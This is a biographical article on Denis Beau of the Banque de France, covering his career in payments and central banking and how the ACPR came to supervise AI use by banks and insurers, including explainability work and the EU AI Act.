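# Denis Beau, First Deputy Governor of the Banque de France: his career and how AI entered his remit

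## Education and rise through the Banque de France, 1986 to 2017

Denis Beau, born in 1962, is the First Deputy Governor of the Banque de France, the French central bank, where he has worked since 1986. On the Governor's behalf, he also chairs the ACPR (Autorité de contrôle prudentiel et de résolution), which supervises banks and insurers in France. That role brings AI into his remit, because banks and insurers use AI in decisions such as whom to lend to and what to charge for a policy, and the ACPR has to supervise that use.

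### Three institutions

A Governor and two Deputy Governors run the Banque de France. The Council of Ministers appoints them for six-year terms, renewable once. Because France uses the euro, the Governing Council of the European Central Bank (ECB) sets its interest rates as part of monetary policy for the whole euro area, and the Banque de France carries out its share of these decisions. Its Governor, Emmanuel Moulin since June 2026, sits on the Governing Council. The Governor also chairs the ACPR, according to the Banque de France.

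The ACPR is an administrative authority attached to the central bank. Its main task is prudential supervision, checking that banks and insurers are sound enough to meet their obligations. It also protects their customers. The "resolution" in its name means the orderly handling of institutions that fail.

Banks, unlike insurers, are also supervised at the European level. The ECB directly supervises the largest banks in the euro area and leaves the smaller ones to national authorities such as the ACPR. Beau is a member of the ECB's Supervisory Board, which prepares its supervisory decisions. His published diary, the Banque de France's *Calendrier de Denis Beau* (2025), shows how these duties overlap. In December 2025 he had a two-day Supervisory Board meeting in Frankfurt on the 4th and 5th, meetings of the central bank's management committee and the ACPR's full decision-making college on the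 8th, and another Supervisory Board meeting, by video, on the 12th.

### Studies and first posts, 1986 to 2007

Beau graduated from the Institut d'études politiques de Paris (Sciences Po) and received an MBA from INSEAD, a business school near Paris. Biographies differ on whether he received the MBA before or after he joined the Banque de France in 1986. The bank's official biography, *Denis Beau*, and the press release on his reappointment (Banque de France, 2024) put both degrees before his arrival. In two older biographies for conference audiences, Salzburg Global's *Denis Beau* and the Paris Fintech Forum's *Denis Beau*, he joined the bank after Sciences Po and "subsequently" received the MBA.

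The question remains open, and counting the biographies on each side does not help much. The two conference texts share the same wording on this point and probably come from a single original, and the two central bank texts are also near-copies of each other. None of the four gives a year for the degree. If the older version is right, Beau studied at INSEAD while already on the bank's staff. He could have done so between 1986 and 1993, when no biography lists a new post for him.

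Beau's first job was as a financial analyst in the Corporate Balance Sheet Department, which studies the accounts of French companies. From 1993 to 2007 he held management posts in two directorates, Financial Markets and Payments and Market Infrastructures. The latter deals with the systems that banks use to pay one another and exchange securities. This work includes clearing (establishing who owes what to whom) and settlement (the final transfer of the money or securities). The biographies do not list his individual posts or how long he spent in each directorate. In 1997 and 1998 he was seconded to the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, where he represented the Banque de France.

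An act of November 2001 expanded the central bank's duties in payments by giving it the task of overseeing the security of non-cash means of payment. It had to analyse the threats, set minimum security objectives in consultation with the firms involved, and make sure that the firms met them. In 2004, Beau and Woelfel published *The resilience of post market infrastructures*, an article on the systems that handle a trade after the buyer and seller have agreed on it.

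### Basel, 2007 to 2008

In 2007 Beau moved to Basel to head the secretariat of the Committee on Payment and Settlement Systems (CPSS). The central bank governors of the Group of Ten, a group of large industrial economies, had created the committee in 1990. According to the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which hosts it, the CPSS was one of the governors' main permanent committees, alongside the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision and the Committee on the Global Financial System. It was renamed the Committee on Payments and Market Infrastructures (CPMI) in September 2014. According to the BIS's *About the CPMI*, its members monitor risks in payment, clearing and settlement systems and agree on international standards for them, and central banks also use it to cooperate in overseeing cross-border systems.

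Beau arrived as the financial crisis was beginning. In *Updates on CPSS Activities*, his slides for a payments conference that November, Beau (2007) judged that the world's payment and settlement systems had shown "good resilience" to the turbulence, though a few important systems had faced unusual conditions. Transaction volumes had risen, and central counterparties, which stand between the two sides of a trade and guarantee it, had made larger and more frequent margin calls (demands for collateral).

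Timothy Geithner, then president of the New York Fed, chaired the committee. In May 2008 it published a report on foreign exchange settlement risk, the danger that one party to a currency trade pays but never receives the currency it bought. Geithner said the industry had made significant progress but still had exposures to deal with, according to *Central bankers call for more action to reduce foreign exchange settlement risk* (Langton, 2008).

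Beau's role is clearer in the report that followed in June, the BIS's *System interdependencies* (2008), because he chaired the working group that wrote it. The report examined how a breakdown in one place can hold up payments elsewhere when payment systems depend on one another, for example because the same large bank takes part in several of them or because several use the same messaging network. The working group called for broad coordination among interdependent parties and recommended that central banks and other authorities review their policies. The committee undertook to review its own standards, especially those on operational risk (such as a technical failure) and liquidity risk (a participant lacking the cash to pay on time).

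### Economics and international relations, 2008 to 2011

Beau returned to Paris in mid-2008 as Deputy Director General of Economics and International Relations. Daniel Heller of the Swiss National Bank took over the Basel secretariat, as Central Banking's *SNB's Heller to head Basel payments committee* reported.

Beau's most substantial publication of these years was a 2011 paper with Clerc and Mojon. *Macro-prudential policy and the conduct of monetary policy* examines whether the two policies might interfere with each other. Monetary policy uses interest rates to keep prices stable. Macroprudential policy tries to keep the financial system as a whole stable, for instance by making banks build up capital while credit is growing too fast. Both act partly through bank lending, so each has side effects on the other. They can conflict when an asset bubble forms while inflation is low. Restricting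 credit restrains the bubble, but it also slows the economy and lowers inflation further. The central bank then has reason to cut interest rates, which may encourage banks to take the risks that the restriction was meant to curb. In a boom with high inflation, the policies do not conflict in this way, because both call for restraint.

To find out how much this matters, the three economists used a model of the economy that included housing and credit, estimated on euro-area and American data for 1985 to 2010. They compared four arrangements, in which interest rates either did or did not respond to credit growth and a separate macroprudential authority either did or did not exist. Under most circumstances, macroprudential policy had only a limited effect on inflation. The choice of arrangement mattered mainly after shocks to asset prices and credit. Prices were then most stable when the central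 bank concentrated on prices and the other authority acted to counter credit growth, and more stable still when the central bank took into account the economic effects of the other authority's actions. These results depend on the model, and the three economists acknowledged that estimates of such models' parameters are very uncertain and that researchers had only recently begun to include a financial sector in them.

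Beau continued this work after his next promotion. In a new version, Beau, Clerc and Mojon (2012) described the effect on inflation under most circumstances as "either a limited or a stabilizing" one. The Central Bank of Chile published further versions in 2013 and 2014.

### Directing operations, 2011 to 2017

Beau became Deputy Director General in 2011, and Director General in 2012, of what his biographies call Financial Stability and Operations. The Governor added "Financial Stability" to the directorate general's name only on 1 February 2016 (Banque de France, *Organisation de la direction générale de la Stabilité financière et des Opérations*, 2016). When Anne Le Lorier, then First Deputy Governor, gave Beau authority to sign for the directorate general in January 2012, his title was Director General of Operations (Banque de France, 2012). The directorate general already had a financial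 stability department that year, so the later change of name did not add a new subject.

The Directorate General Operations handled the central bank's market operations and payments. *Organisation de la direction générale des Opérations* (Banque de France, 2012) sets out its duties as of September 2012. Its staff managed France's foreign exchange and gold reserves, partly from a trading room in New York. They also carried out the French share of the euro area's monetary policy operations, valued the assets that banks pledged as collateral, and kept accounts for the French Treasury and foreign central banks. The financial stability department studied weak points in the financial system. The payments department oversaw payment and securities systems and monitored the safety of cards, transfers and other non-cash payments. It also managed the French component of TARGET2, the euro area's system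 for large payments between banks.

One project team reported directly to the Director General. It coordinated the work of the French, German, Italian and Spanish central banks on TARGET2-Securities, a single European platform for settling securities trades, and had overall responsibility for the project among the four. The platform opened in June 2015, and the last markets moved to it in September 2017. At a meeting in Paris that December, Beau (2017), in *Opening remarks*, summed up the decade since TARGET2 had started with the words "What a journey!" He also spoke for the bank on a smaller scheme of the period, a planned payment system in France for the Chinese currency, in an interview for GlobalCapital's *Paris to offer regional connection*.

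Beau spent a large part of his career on payments and market infrastructure, but the record does not allow an exact figure. He worked on payments throughout the Basel post but not during his three years in economics. The proportion for 1993 to 2007 is unknown. By 2016, three of the directorate general's seven departments handled payment systems, European market infrastructure and banking services, while the other four covered markets, monetary policy operations, risk and compliance, and financial stability. In the Banque de France press release of January 2024, Beau gave payments a similar weight, naming the security of means of payment as one of his three fields of expertise, after the implementation of monetary policy and the prevention and management of financial crises. None of the biographies lists a post in computing or data science.

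As Director General he also represented the bank on three international bodies: the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, the Committee on the Global Financial System and the Euro Retail Payments Board. The Basel Committee agrees on standards for how much capital and liquidity banks must hold. According to Salzburg Global, he also co-chaired its group on macroprudential supervision. The group's work was close to the subject of his 2011 paper, which discussed the committee's then-recent decision to make banks hold extra capital during credit booms. In the Committee on the Global Financial System, central bankers look for signs of stress in financial markets. The Euro Retail Payments Board, which the ECB chairs, brings together the providers of everyday payment services, such as cards and transfers, and the people and businesses that use them.

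Beau chaired the first meeting of the National Cashless Payments Committee on 4 April 2016. One purpose of the committee was to settle France's position before such European meetings. The finance minister had set its guidelines the previous October. A banker and a representative of corporate treasurers served as vice-chairs, according to the French banking federation (FBF) press release *Lancement des travaux du Comité national des paiements scripturaux* (2016). The committee was to make it easier to pay by card or transfer, help spread contactless and instant payments, consider the future of the cheque, and keep track of innovation in non-cash payments.

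The Comité national des paiements scripturaux (2016) reported that by November 2016 contactless payments made up 20.1 per cent of card payments under 20 euros. For 2017 its members planned to continue a survey of French innovation in payments, with particular attention to mobile phone payments, and to agree on common technical and security arrangements for instant transfers, which were due to start in November 2017. By then Beau had left the directorate general and had been a Deputy Governor since 1 August 2017.

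## Deputy Governor and designated chairman of the ACPR, 2017 to 2026

### Appointments and term of office

Beau started as Second Deputy Governor, the junior of the two deputy posts. He seems to have replaced Robert Ophèle, who became chairman of the Autorité des marchés financiers (AMF), the French financial markets regulator, on the same day, according to ETFGI's *Robert Ophèle appointed chairmain of the Autorité des marchés financiers*. As Deputy Governor, Ophèle had been responsible for the legal department, as Banque de France's *Délégation de signature* (2017) shows, and Beau took charge of it when he arrived.

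Five and a half months later, the President promoted Beau to First Deputy Governor and gave his old post to Sylvie Goulard, through the *Décret du 17 janvier 2018 portant nomination des sous-gouverneurs* (2018), published in the Journal officiel. Central Banking's *People* reported that Beau succeeded Anne Le Lorier. On 12 January 2024, the Council of Ministers reappointed him on the proposal of the Minister for the Economy. The Banque de France announced this as his second term.

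His mandate should therefore end in mid-January 2030. The bank has not announced this date, which is inferred from the six-year term. The law allows only one renewal, so he could not expect a third term as First Deputy Governor. Beau reaches the post's age limit of 65 in 2027, but this should not shorten his mandate. Under *Article L142-8 of the French Monetary and Financial Code*, as translated into English by French Business Law, a Deputy Governor who reaches the limit stays until the current term ends.

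Under the same article, neither the Governor nor the government can dismiss him alone. He can lose the post early only for incapacity or serious misconduct, and only if a majority of the bank's General Council, which deliberates on its national activities, asks for his removal. For three years after leaving, he would keep his salary and need the council's agreement to take almost any job.

### Representing the Governor at the ACPR

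By law, the Governor "or the Deputy Governor he appoints to represent him" (French Business Law's translation) chairs the ACPR's supervisory college. Its nineteen members include the chairman of the AMF, judges from France's highest courts, four specialists in insurance and four in banking. The full college sets the ACPR's budget, internal rules and supervisory priorities, and discusses questions common to banking and insurance.

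Smaller groups of the same members deal with individual firms. The banking and insurance sub-colleges have eight members each and handle cases and general questions in their own sectors, under *Article L612-7 of the French Monetary and Financial Code* (French Business Law) and the articles around it. A third group of eight, the restricted formation, takes cases that concern both sectors, such as the supervision of a financial conglomerate (a group active in both banking and insurance) or the purchase of a shareholding that would significantly affect firms in both. The chairman or vice-chair can also send it a case from a single sector, for instance because the case matters for financial stability.

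Beau's place in these bodies depends on decisions by the Governor. In the earliest known decision, made in November 2017, before Beau's promotion, then Governor François Villeroy de Galhau designated him for a single sitting of the full college on 1 December (Banque de France, 2017). On 18 October 2018, Villeroy de Galhau made a standing designation, naming Beau to chair the restricted formation and to represent him in the two sub-colleges, with Goulard as stand-in (Banque de France, 2018). He signed a nearly identical decision on 1 March 2023. The only substantive change was that it named Agnès Bénassy-Quéré, who had become Second Deputy Governor, as stand-in (Banque de France, 2023).

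These standing decisions are narrower than Beau's usual title suggests. Under the published decisions, he acts for the Governor in the groups that decide individual cases, while the Governor remains chairman of the authority. The decisions do not mention the full college, and they do not cover the ACPR's separate resolution college. Villeroy de Galhau signed a one-off designation for the resolution college's sitting of 29 November 2019 (Banque de France, 2019). Beau's official biographies state more simply that the Governor appointed him "to represent him as Chairman".

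The designated deputy can also take some decisions without a meeting. In the ACPR's *Décision n° 2026-C-25 du 22 juin 2026 portant délégation de compétences* (2026), the college delegated 41 kinds of decision to the Governor or the Deputy Governor who represents him. Many are routine, such as authorising a currency exchange office, withdrawing a licence at the firm's own request or approving a bank's new board members. More important ones include approving many changes in a bank's ownership, though a takeover by an outside buyer goes to the college if the bank has more than €1 billion in assets. For some banking matters, the chairman approves a draft and the ECB makes the decision.

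The chairman may also order any supervised firm to comply with its obligations by a set deadline. This is probably the strongest delegated power, because it covers every rule the ACPR enforces.

The ACPR's vice-chair is Jean-Paul Faugère, who has held the office since July 2020, although some descriptions wrongly give Beau that title. The two posts have different duties and appointment procedures. The Governor chooses which deputy represents him, whereas ministers appoint the vice-chair for five years, after the finance committees of both houses of parliament have given an opinion. The vice-chair must have experience in insurance. Faugère began his career in the finance ministry's insurance inspectorate, as he told the Assemblée nationale at his confirmation hearing in 2020. Ministers renewed his appointment from 16 July 2025, according to the Journal officiel's *Arrêté du 15 avril 2025 portant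 nomination du vice-président du collège* (2025).

The distinction has practical effects in insurance. Under *Article L612-12 of the French Monetary and Financial Code*, as published by French Business Law, the vice-chairman presides over the insurance sub-college and proposes its agenda, which the chairman then sets. Beau attends as the Governor's representative but does not normally lead the sub-college. The confusion may come from the ACPR's page *Restricted session of the Supervisory College*, last updated in June 2023, which lists Beau as "designated deputy governor" directly between the chairman and the vice-chairman.

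### A new Governor in 2026

Emmanuel Moulin replaced Villeroy de Galhau on 2 June 2026. Moulin had been secretary general of the French presidency and, before that, head of the Treasury. Sorrentino (2026) reported in *Banque de France, a painful OK for the appointment of Emmanuel Moulin* that the vote in the National Assembly went against him, but that the result in the Senate kept the opposition below the level needed for a veto. The change did not affect Beau's term because Deputy Governors have their own mandates. The Banque de France (2026) announced that Moulin would work alongside Beau and Bénassy-Quéré.

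It did affect the paperwork behind Beau's powers. Deputy Governors have no fixed duties in law and perform whatever functions the Governor delegates to them. On his first day, Moulin signed a delegation that lets Beau sign decisions, contracts and other binding documents in the Governor's name. As published by the Banque de France (2026), it covers these parts of the bank:

- the General Secretariat
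- the General Inspectorate and the other services under the Comptroller General, who runs internal audit
- human resources
- services to the economy and the branch network
- means of payment, including cash
- information systems

Beau may not use this authority to appoint directors general, their deputies, heads of department, regional directors or the ethics officer. He may delegate parts of it, and did so the same day in a decision published by the Banque de France (2026). It authorised the ethics officer, Patrick Haas, to sign decisions made after advice from the bank's committee on incompatibilities when Beau is absent.

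The first four items on the list were already delegated to Beau in August 2017, when he became Second Deputy Governor (Banque de France, 2017). Villeroy de Galhau assigned Beau's old directorate general, Financial Stability and Operations, to Le Lorier in a separate decision published the same day (Banque de France, 2017). Beau did not take it over when he succeeded Le Lorier. His portfolio stayed almost the same, gaining only banknote production (Banque de France, 2018). A year later, a directorate for statistical engineering had replaced legal services in his portfolio (Banque de France, 2019).

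By 2026 Beau's delegations had grown to include two large areas, means of payment and information systems. He was returning to payments, a subject he had worked on for much of his career, and was now also responsible for the bank's own computing. He still signs for Financial Stability and Operations only when Bénassy-Quéré is away. These delegations concern the central bank's departments, so they do not determine his position at the ACPR.

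No decision by Moulin designating Beau at the ACPR is publicly known. The 2023 designation has no end date and may have remained in force. The ACPR's decision of 22 June 2026 refers to the designated Deputy Governor without naming anyone. A Banque de France organisation chart dated 1 September 2026 names only Moulin, as chairman, and Faugère, as vice-chairman, but it lists offices and would not necessarily include a representative.

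The Banque de France's governance page still listed Beau as the Governor's representative in late November 2026, almost six months after Moulin arrived, and this is the best evidence that he has kept the role. The page is not fully reliable, because it also lists the current Governor as chair of the Bank for International Settlements since January 2022, more than four years before Moulin took office. Some of its text clearly dates from Villeroy de Galhau's time. Beau probably still represents the Governor at the ACPR, but a signed decision would be better evidence.

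### Seats on other bodies

Beau also sits on the board of the AMF. His biographies give dates for most of his posts, but not for that seat or his place on the ECB's Supervisory Board. The table combines the current official biography from the Banque de France with an older one from the Paris Fintech Forum.

| Body | Beau's role | Start |
|---|---|---|
| ECB Committee on Controlling (management control) | Chair | 9 January 2018 |
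| Analytical Group on Vulnerabilities, Financial Stability Board (FSB) | Chair | March 2019 |
| ECB Budget Committee | Chair | 1 January 2023 |
| Observatory for the Security of Payment Means | Chairman | 17 January 2024 |
| CPMI-IOSCO steering group | Co-chair | August 2025 |
| FSB working group on modernisation | Co-chair | 20 March 2026 |

The first two posts no longer appear in his official biography, so he has presumably given them up. The FSB brings together finance ministries, central banks and regulators to watch for risks in the global financial system. The CPMI-IOSCO group is a joint body of the Basel payments committee, whose secretariat Beau ran in 2007 and 2008, and the international organisation of securities regulators. At the bank, he also chairs the committee that monitors the staff pension fund's investments.

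The sources conflict on who chairs the Observatory for the Security of Payment Means, a French body concerned with fraud and security in non-cash payments. According to his biography, Beau has chaired it since January 2024, but the Governor is listed as chair in both the bank's announcement of Moulin's appointment and its September 2026 chart. The most likely explanation is that the Governor holds the office and Beau acts for him, as at the ACPR.

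### One month in the diary: June 2025

The 26 entries in Beau's diary for June 2025, published by the Banque de France, give an idea of how these roles fit together. Six concern the ACPR, and six are meetings of the ECB or the European Systemic Risk Board, which monitors risks to the EU's financial system as a whole. Only four deal with the central bank's internal affairs, although the departments he signs for make up much of the institution. The diary lists meetings and public events, so desk work such as signing documents would not appear in it.

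Beau attended the ACPR's resolution college on 10 June, its insurance sub-college on the 18th, its full college on the 23rd and its banking sub-college on the 25th. No meeting of the restricted formation, which the Governor had designated him to chair, is listed that month, perhaps because it meets only when a case requires it. Beau also had a working meeting with Claudia Buch, who chairs the ECB's Supervisory Board, when she visited the ACPR on the 4th, and he opened an ECB workshop for ACPR staff on the 17th.

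At the European level, the Supervisory Board met by video on 12 and 13 June. Beau attended the ECB's macroprudential forum and two meetings of its task force on simplification. On 23 June, meetings of the task force, the Basel payments committee and the full college of the ACPR clashed, and he attended only part of the Basel meeting.

That month he also attended meetings of the AMF board, the Observatory for the Security of Payment Means and a committee of the BIS Innovation Hub, and met an official of the Bank of Japan. Within the bank, he attended the management committee, the General Council and the central works council, and ended the month by visiting a building site at Vic-le-Comte, in central France. He also spoke at five outside events or workshops. At a supervisors' conference in Ljubljana he joined a panel on regulation, growth and competitiveness, and at a payments technology event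 in Paris he gave a closing speech on supporting innovation "dans un cadre de confiance" (within a framework of trust).

Beau's published diary for June 2025 lists no regular meeting on AI, and no entry mentions AI by name. The diary gives few agendas, so AI may well have come up in some of these meetings.

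## How digital innovation and AI entered his remit, 2017 to 2024

Digital innovation became part of Beau's work through his portfolio as Deputy Governor and through the ACPR, which mattered much more for AI.

### Innovation in his portfolio

Beau's official Banque de France biography lists "innovation" among his tasks as Deputy Governor, along with micro-prudential activities (the supervision of individual firms), cash, the branch network and the bank's internal management. It does not explain what "innovation" covers, and the bank's structure only partly supports the description. On the bank's organisation chart of 1 September 2026, the directorate for innovation and financial market infrastructure is part of Financial Stability and Operations. Bénassy-Quéré, not Beau, normally signs for that directorate general, under a decision published by the Banque de France (2026).

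The biography could still be right, because Beau may follow innovation policy and speak about it without the power to sign for it. Some innovation probably also takes place in departments he signs for, such as information systems, which has a directorate for data and analytics. The chart shows the position in 2026, and the innovation directorate may have been elsewhere in earlier years. Even so, Beau seems to be responsible mainly for supervising how banks and insurers use AI, which is the ACPR's work, and secondarily for the central bank's own use of AI, through his authority over its computing.

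### The ACPR's first work on AI, 2016 to 2020

The ACPR was already working on financial technology when Beau became a Deputy Governor. On 1 June 2016 it created a FinTech Innovation unit, reporting directly to the secretary general, who runs the ACPR's staff. The unit was to be the first point of contact for fintechs (companies that use new technology to provide financial services) seeking a licence. The ACPR (2016) announced that the unit would also assess the risks and opportunities of innovation and propose changes to regulation and supervision where necessary. Its first head was Nathalie Beaudemoulin, previously deputy director of the department that handled licensing.

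AI became a subject in its own right in 2018, after ACPR surveys of banking and insurance found rapid growth in AI projects. The Governor announced a task force on AI at that year's Paris Fintech Forum, and the ACPR set it up in March. Its members came from more than 30 institutions, including banks, insurers, fintechs and public authorities. They answered three questionnaires and met four times, according to La Revue de l'ACPR's *Publication du document de réflexion de l'ACPR sur l'impact de l'Intelligence Artificielle* (2019).

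The ACPR published the resulting discussion paper on 20 December 2018. Financial firms were keen on AI, but few yet used it in key functions. Projects were often least advanced in the processes most sensitive for a supervisor. The ACPR's summary, *Artificial intelligence*, names biased algorithms and cyber risks as dangers of the technology itself, and adds the risk that a few companies might come to dominate its supply. The paper called for work on minimum standards for governing and controlling AI, and on explainability, which is how well people can understand why an AI system produced a given result.

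In 2019 the ACPR studied these questions with a few volunteer firms. One workshop looked at algorithms that flagged suspicious transactions alongside a bank's existing rules. Others dealt with credit scoring and a model that pre-filled home insurance quotes. In the insurance case, accuracy was not enough, because the insurer also had a legal duty to offer a product that met the customer's needs.

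In *Governance of Artificial Intelligence in Finance* (2020), Dupont, Fliche and Yang of the innovation unit used this work to propose four criteria for judging an AI system: proper data management, performance, stability over time and explainability. A firm usually cannot maximise all four at once. For example, it may have to give up some accuracy to get a model that people can understand.

They also distinguished four levels of explanation, which Dupont (2022), in *ACPR Tech Sprint on the explainability of artificial intelligence*, later described in more detail:

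| Level | Question to answer | How to answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | What is the algorithm for, and how does it work in technical terms? | Compare inputs with outputs, or consult an information sheet |
| Justification | Why did it produce this result? | Give simplified reasons, possibly with examples of what would have changed the result |
| Approximation | How does it work? | Apply explanatory methods to the model, or analyse its structure |
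| Replication | How can one prove that it works correctly? | Review the code line by line and examine the model and all its data |

The right level of explanation depends on the audience and the risk. A customer who suspects unfair treatment needs one that is easy to understand, while an auditor needs technical detail.

Dupont, Fliche and Yang recommended that auditors examine a system's code, data and documentation and also test it from the outside, for instance by comparing its results with those of a rival model. A supervisor would need its own expertise in data science to do this. They also found that firms tended to neglect the risk of an algorithm reinforcing existing biases, which they attributed to the industry having so far introduced AI mainly in less critical processes.

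### Testing explanations in 2021

In June and July 2021 the ACPR tried out some of these ideas in its first Tech Sprint, a short competition for teams of professionals and students. Four lenders took part as partners, according to the ACPR (2021): BPCE, Crédit Mutuel Arkéa, Société Générale and Younited Credit. The lenders trained models to predict which personal borrowers would default. The teams had to explain the models' behaviour without seeing the models or the training data. They could only submit borrowers' details and receive predictions.

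About a dozen teams presented in each of the two sessions. The most prominent method was SHAP, which estimates how much each piece of information about a borrower contributed to a prediction. Its charts are fairly easy to read, but it requires a lot of computation, and Dupont noted that several experts question its value. The teams also struggled to identify the type of model in each black box. This suggests that an auditor who can only query a system will learn less than one who can also examine its code and data, which supports the two-part approach of 2020. The Tech Sprint did not measure the models' accuracy, and it covered only a few models for one type of decision.

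The choice of personal credit turned out to be timely, because the European Commission proposed the AI Act, the EU's regulation on artificial intelligence, while the ACPR was preparing the event. The proposal listed credit scoring as the only high-risk use in finance. The final law also lists risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance.

Little of this early work can be credited to Beau personally. The Governor announced the task force and was the one quoted in the press release on the first paper, the ACPR's *Artificial intelligence* (2018). ACPR staff wrote the 2020 paper and the report on the Tech Sprint. As the Governor's representative at the ACPR, Beau may have discussed these projects, but no known document shows that he took part in them.

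### From innovation unit to directorate

By September 2024, Olivier Fliche, who wrote the 2020 paper with two others, was running the innovation unit, which still reported directly to the secretary general (ACPR, 2024). The organisation chart for June 2025 shows the same arrangement (ACPR, 2025). On 10 July 2025, the secretary general, Nathalie Aufauvre, signed ACPR's *Organisation des services de l'Autorité de contrôle prudentiel et de résolution* (2025), which placed the unit in a new Innovation, Data and Technological Risks Directorate, together with a division for data quality and supervisory methods and another for technological risks.

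The formal duties on AI belong to the technological risks division. It carries out the market surveillance required by the AI Act, which means checking selected AI systems. It also coordinates with other French and European authorities and helps inspectors with methods. Under DORA, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which covers computer and cyber risk in finance, it follows cyber incidents and joins the European teams that oversee critical technology suppliers. A later decision, ACPR's *Organisation des services de l'Autorité de contrôle prudentiel et de résolution* (2026), left these tasks unchanged. Fliche heads the directorate, and Romain Vergès was in charge of the division in March 2026, according to the ACPR (2026) chart.

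### From digital money to SupTech, 2021 to 2023

Beau's statements on technology in 2021 and 2022 were closer to his background in payments. In 2021 he discussed the Banque de France's work on a wholesale central bank digital currency (CBDC) at a symposium of OMFIF, a forum for central banks and investors. A wholesale CBDC is a digital form of central bank money that financial institutions would use to settle transactions with one another. OMFIF published the conversation as *Banque de France's wholesale CBDC project* (2021). In July 2021, Beau said in *New technologies and monetary policy frameworks* (2021) that the bank followed digital technologies because they could change how the economy and the financial system worked.

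In his March 2022 speech *From open banking to open finance*, Beau (2022) discussed extending "open banking", in which banks share account data with other companies at the customer's request, to more of the financial sector. He argued that central banks should help reconcile this openness with security. He was also concerned that new systems for trading tokenised assets (assets recorded as digital tokens on a shared ledger) could split the market. Competition between means of settling trades might then work badly and eventually threaten financial stability. To limit this risk, he wanted central banks to support private efforts such as common standards. The keywords listed for the speech do not include AI.

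By September 2023 he was talking directly about AI as a tool for supervisors. At a Frankfurt conference on SupTech, the technology that supervisors use in their own work, he described a programme started in 2019 to give the ACPR new data-processing and AI tools (Beau, 2023). The programme was part of the Banque de France's strategic plan for 2019 to 2024, and the bank's executive committee monitored it.

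Most of his advice was about management. Senior managers had to support projects visibly, because staff understandably resist changes to how they work. Each project also had to solve a problem that supervisors faced in their daily work, so that the ACPR did not end up with tools nobody used. Supervisors and computing staff therefore worked in the same teams. Beau also wanted the ACPR to recruit more specialists in data science and AI.

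He found generative AI, which produces text or computer code, promising for summarising and classifying information, but he worried about its reliability, data confidentiality and intellectual property. His answer was to experiment early. In May 2023 the Banque de France's innovation centre, Le Lab, had asked outside companies and researchers to suggest uses for the technology.

### The risks of AI: June and July 2024

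Beau gave a fuller account of the risks on 5 June 2024, at a Paris seminar on AI and financial supervision. *The financial supervisor in the age of AI* (Beau, 2024) begins with individual firms. An insurer or bank with a badly calibrated pricing model could lose money on sale after sale until its survival was in doubt. Customers could face discrimination, misuse of their personal data or manipulation. He was especially concerned about opaque algorithms, because a firm that does not understand its AI system's decisions cannot claim to control the risks.

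Beau also described risks to the financial system as a whole. If many firms used similar tools, they might buy and sell at the same time, making market swings larger. They might also come to rely on the same few suppliers, a concern the ACPR had raised in 2018. Beau said this would depend on whether general-purpose models replaced specialised ones, since a market dominated by a few general models would probably have few suppliers.

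The last risk he listed was cyberattack. AI could help attackers write malicious software or imitate a person's voice, and its spread would add technical connections through which a weakness in one system could reach others. He presented this second problem as one of the main reasons for DORA, which was due to take effect in January 2025.

Most of his requests that day were to public authorities. He asked them to quickly develop a common European method for auditing AI systems in finance, and to support European AI suppliers so that firms would have more choice. He also asked supervisors to cooperate across countries and with authorities in other fields, such as competition and data protection. He said the ACPR was ready for the role the AI Act was about to give it.

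The ACPR was by then using AI itself. Its LUCIA tool analyses large volumes of bank transactions so that inspectors can assess how well a bank's own models detect money laundering. At a three-day event shortly before the speech, ACPR staff and outside data scientists had built eight prototypes with generative AI, and the authority planned to develop four further. Beau said human supervisors would always have to do part of the analysis because the work had to be very reliable.

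A month later, at the Point Zero Forum in Zurich, he argued that supervisors should adopt AI "without delay". Beau (2024), in *Artificial intelligence evolution and outcomes*, did not yet consider the technology fully mature, but he was judging the models of mid-2024, which newer ones have since far surpassed. He believed that supervisors who used AI would understand it better when they inspected it elsewhere. He also argued that the more critical a task was, the more of it they should do in-house, because some of their data was too confidential for an outside company's cloud servers. His aim was an "augmented agent", an employee who works with AI rather than being replaced by it.

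### "No cause for alarm": December 2024

Beau (2024) was more reassuring in *Mastering AI in the financial sector*, a speech to the Paris financial industry on 11 December 2024. Firms were asking how much the AI Act would require of them and whether it would stifle innovation. He replied that there was "no cause for alarm". The act requires high-risk systems to have risk management, control of data, records that an auditor can check, and protection against errors and attacks. Banks and insurers already had to meet similar requirements under financial regulation. The ACPR would therefore judge systems by existing principles of good risk management and concentrate on those most likely to cause problems.

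This argument is reasonable for risks inside a firm, but weaker for the dangers to the whole system that Beau had described in June, because a bank with excellent internal controls can still depend on the same supplier as all its competitors. In December, he mentioned risks to the system's stability only briefly.

However, he identified two new technical problems, explainability and fairness. As the ACPR had in its 2020 paper, he distinguished between the explanations that employees, auditors and customers need. Employees had to understand a tool well enough to avoid either trusting it blindly or rejecting everything it produced. On fairness, he warned that forbidding an algorithm to use a protected characteristic does not guarantee fair results. The problem is particularly difficult in lending and insurance, where firms routinely group customers by risk.

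He asked firms to hire and train people who understood how their algorithms worked, and warned that the ACPR would not simply "tick boxes". He said the ACPR would also have to acquire new skills, develop rules on explainability and fairness, and create a method for auditing AI systems. He invited firms to volunteer to help with this work before the AI Act's main deadline for the sector, then set for 2026. The ACPR had no division with formal duties on AI until the reorganisation of July 2025.

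## Preparing to supervise AI, 2025 and 2026

### A legal task and a later date

The AI Act turned the ACPR's interest in AI into a legal task. Article 74(6) of the Union européenne's *Règlement (UE) 2024/1689* (2024), the French text of the Act, normally makes the national financial supervisor responsible for market surveillance of high-risk AI systems that financial firms sell or use in direct connection with a financial service. A bank's software for sorting job applications would probably come under another authority, though the Act also classes recruitment tools as high-risk.

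On 1 July 2026, the ACPR explained to firms how the European Commission's draft guidelines define the high-risk category more precisely. According to its slides, *Encadrement et surveillance de l’IA dans le secteur financier* (2026), classification depends only on a system's intended purpose, so a high-risk system remains high-risk even if an employee makes the final decision. A system that assesses whether someone can repay a loan is high-risk, while one that only sets the interest rate is not. In life insurance, the category includes borrowers' insurance and personal pensions but not investment products.

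It was still unclear whether linear and logistic regression count as AI under the Act. Lenders have long used these fairly simple statistical methods for credit scoring, so the answer will determine whether many older models come under the new rules. The ECB and the European banking and insurance authorities had tried and failed to get the Act changed on this point.

The rules for these systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European standards bodies had not finished the technical standards that firms would use to comply. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay that would depend on when the standards were ready. Parliament and the member states instead agreed on a fixed date, 2 December 2027, and the change became law in July 2026 as the Union européenne's *Règlement (UE) 2026/1744* (2026). Firms gained 16 months and a date they could plan for, but the rules will apply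 even if the standards are still not ready.

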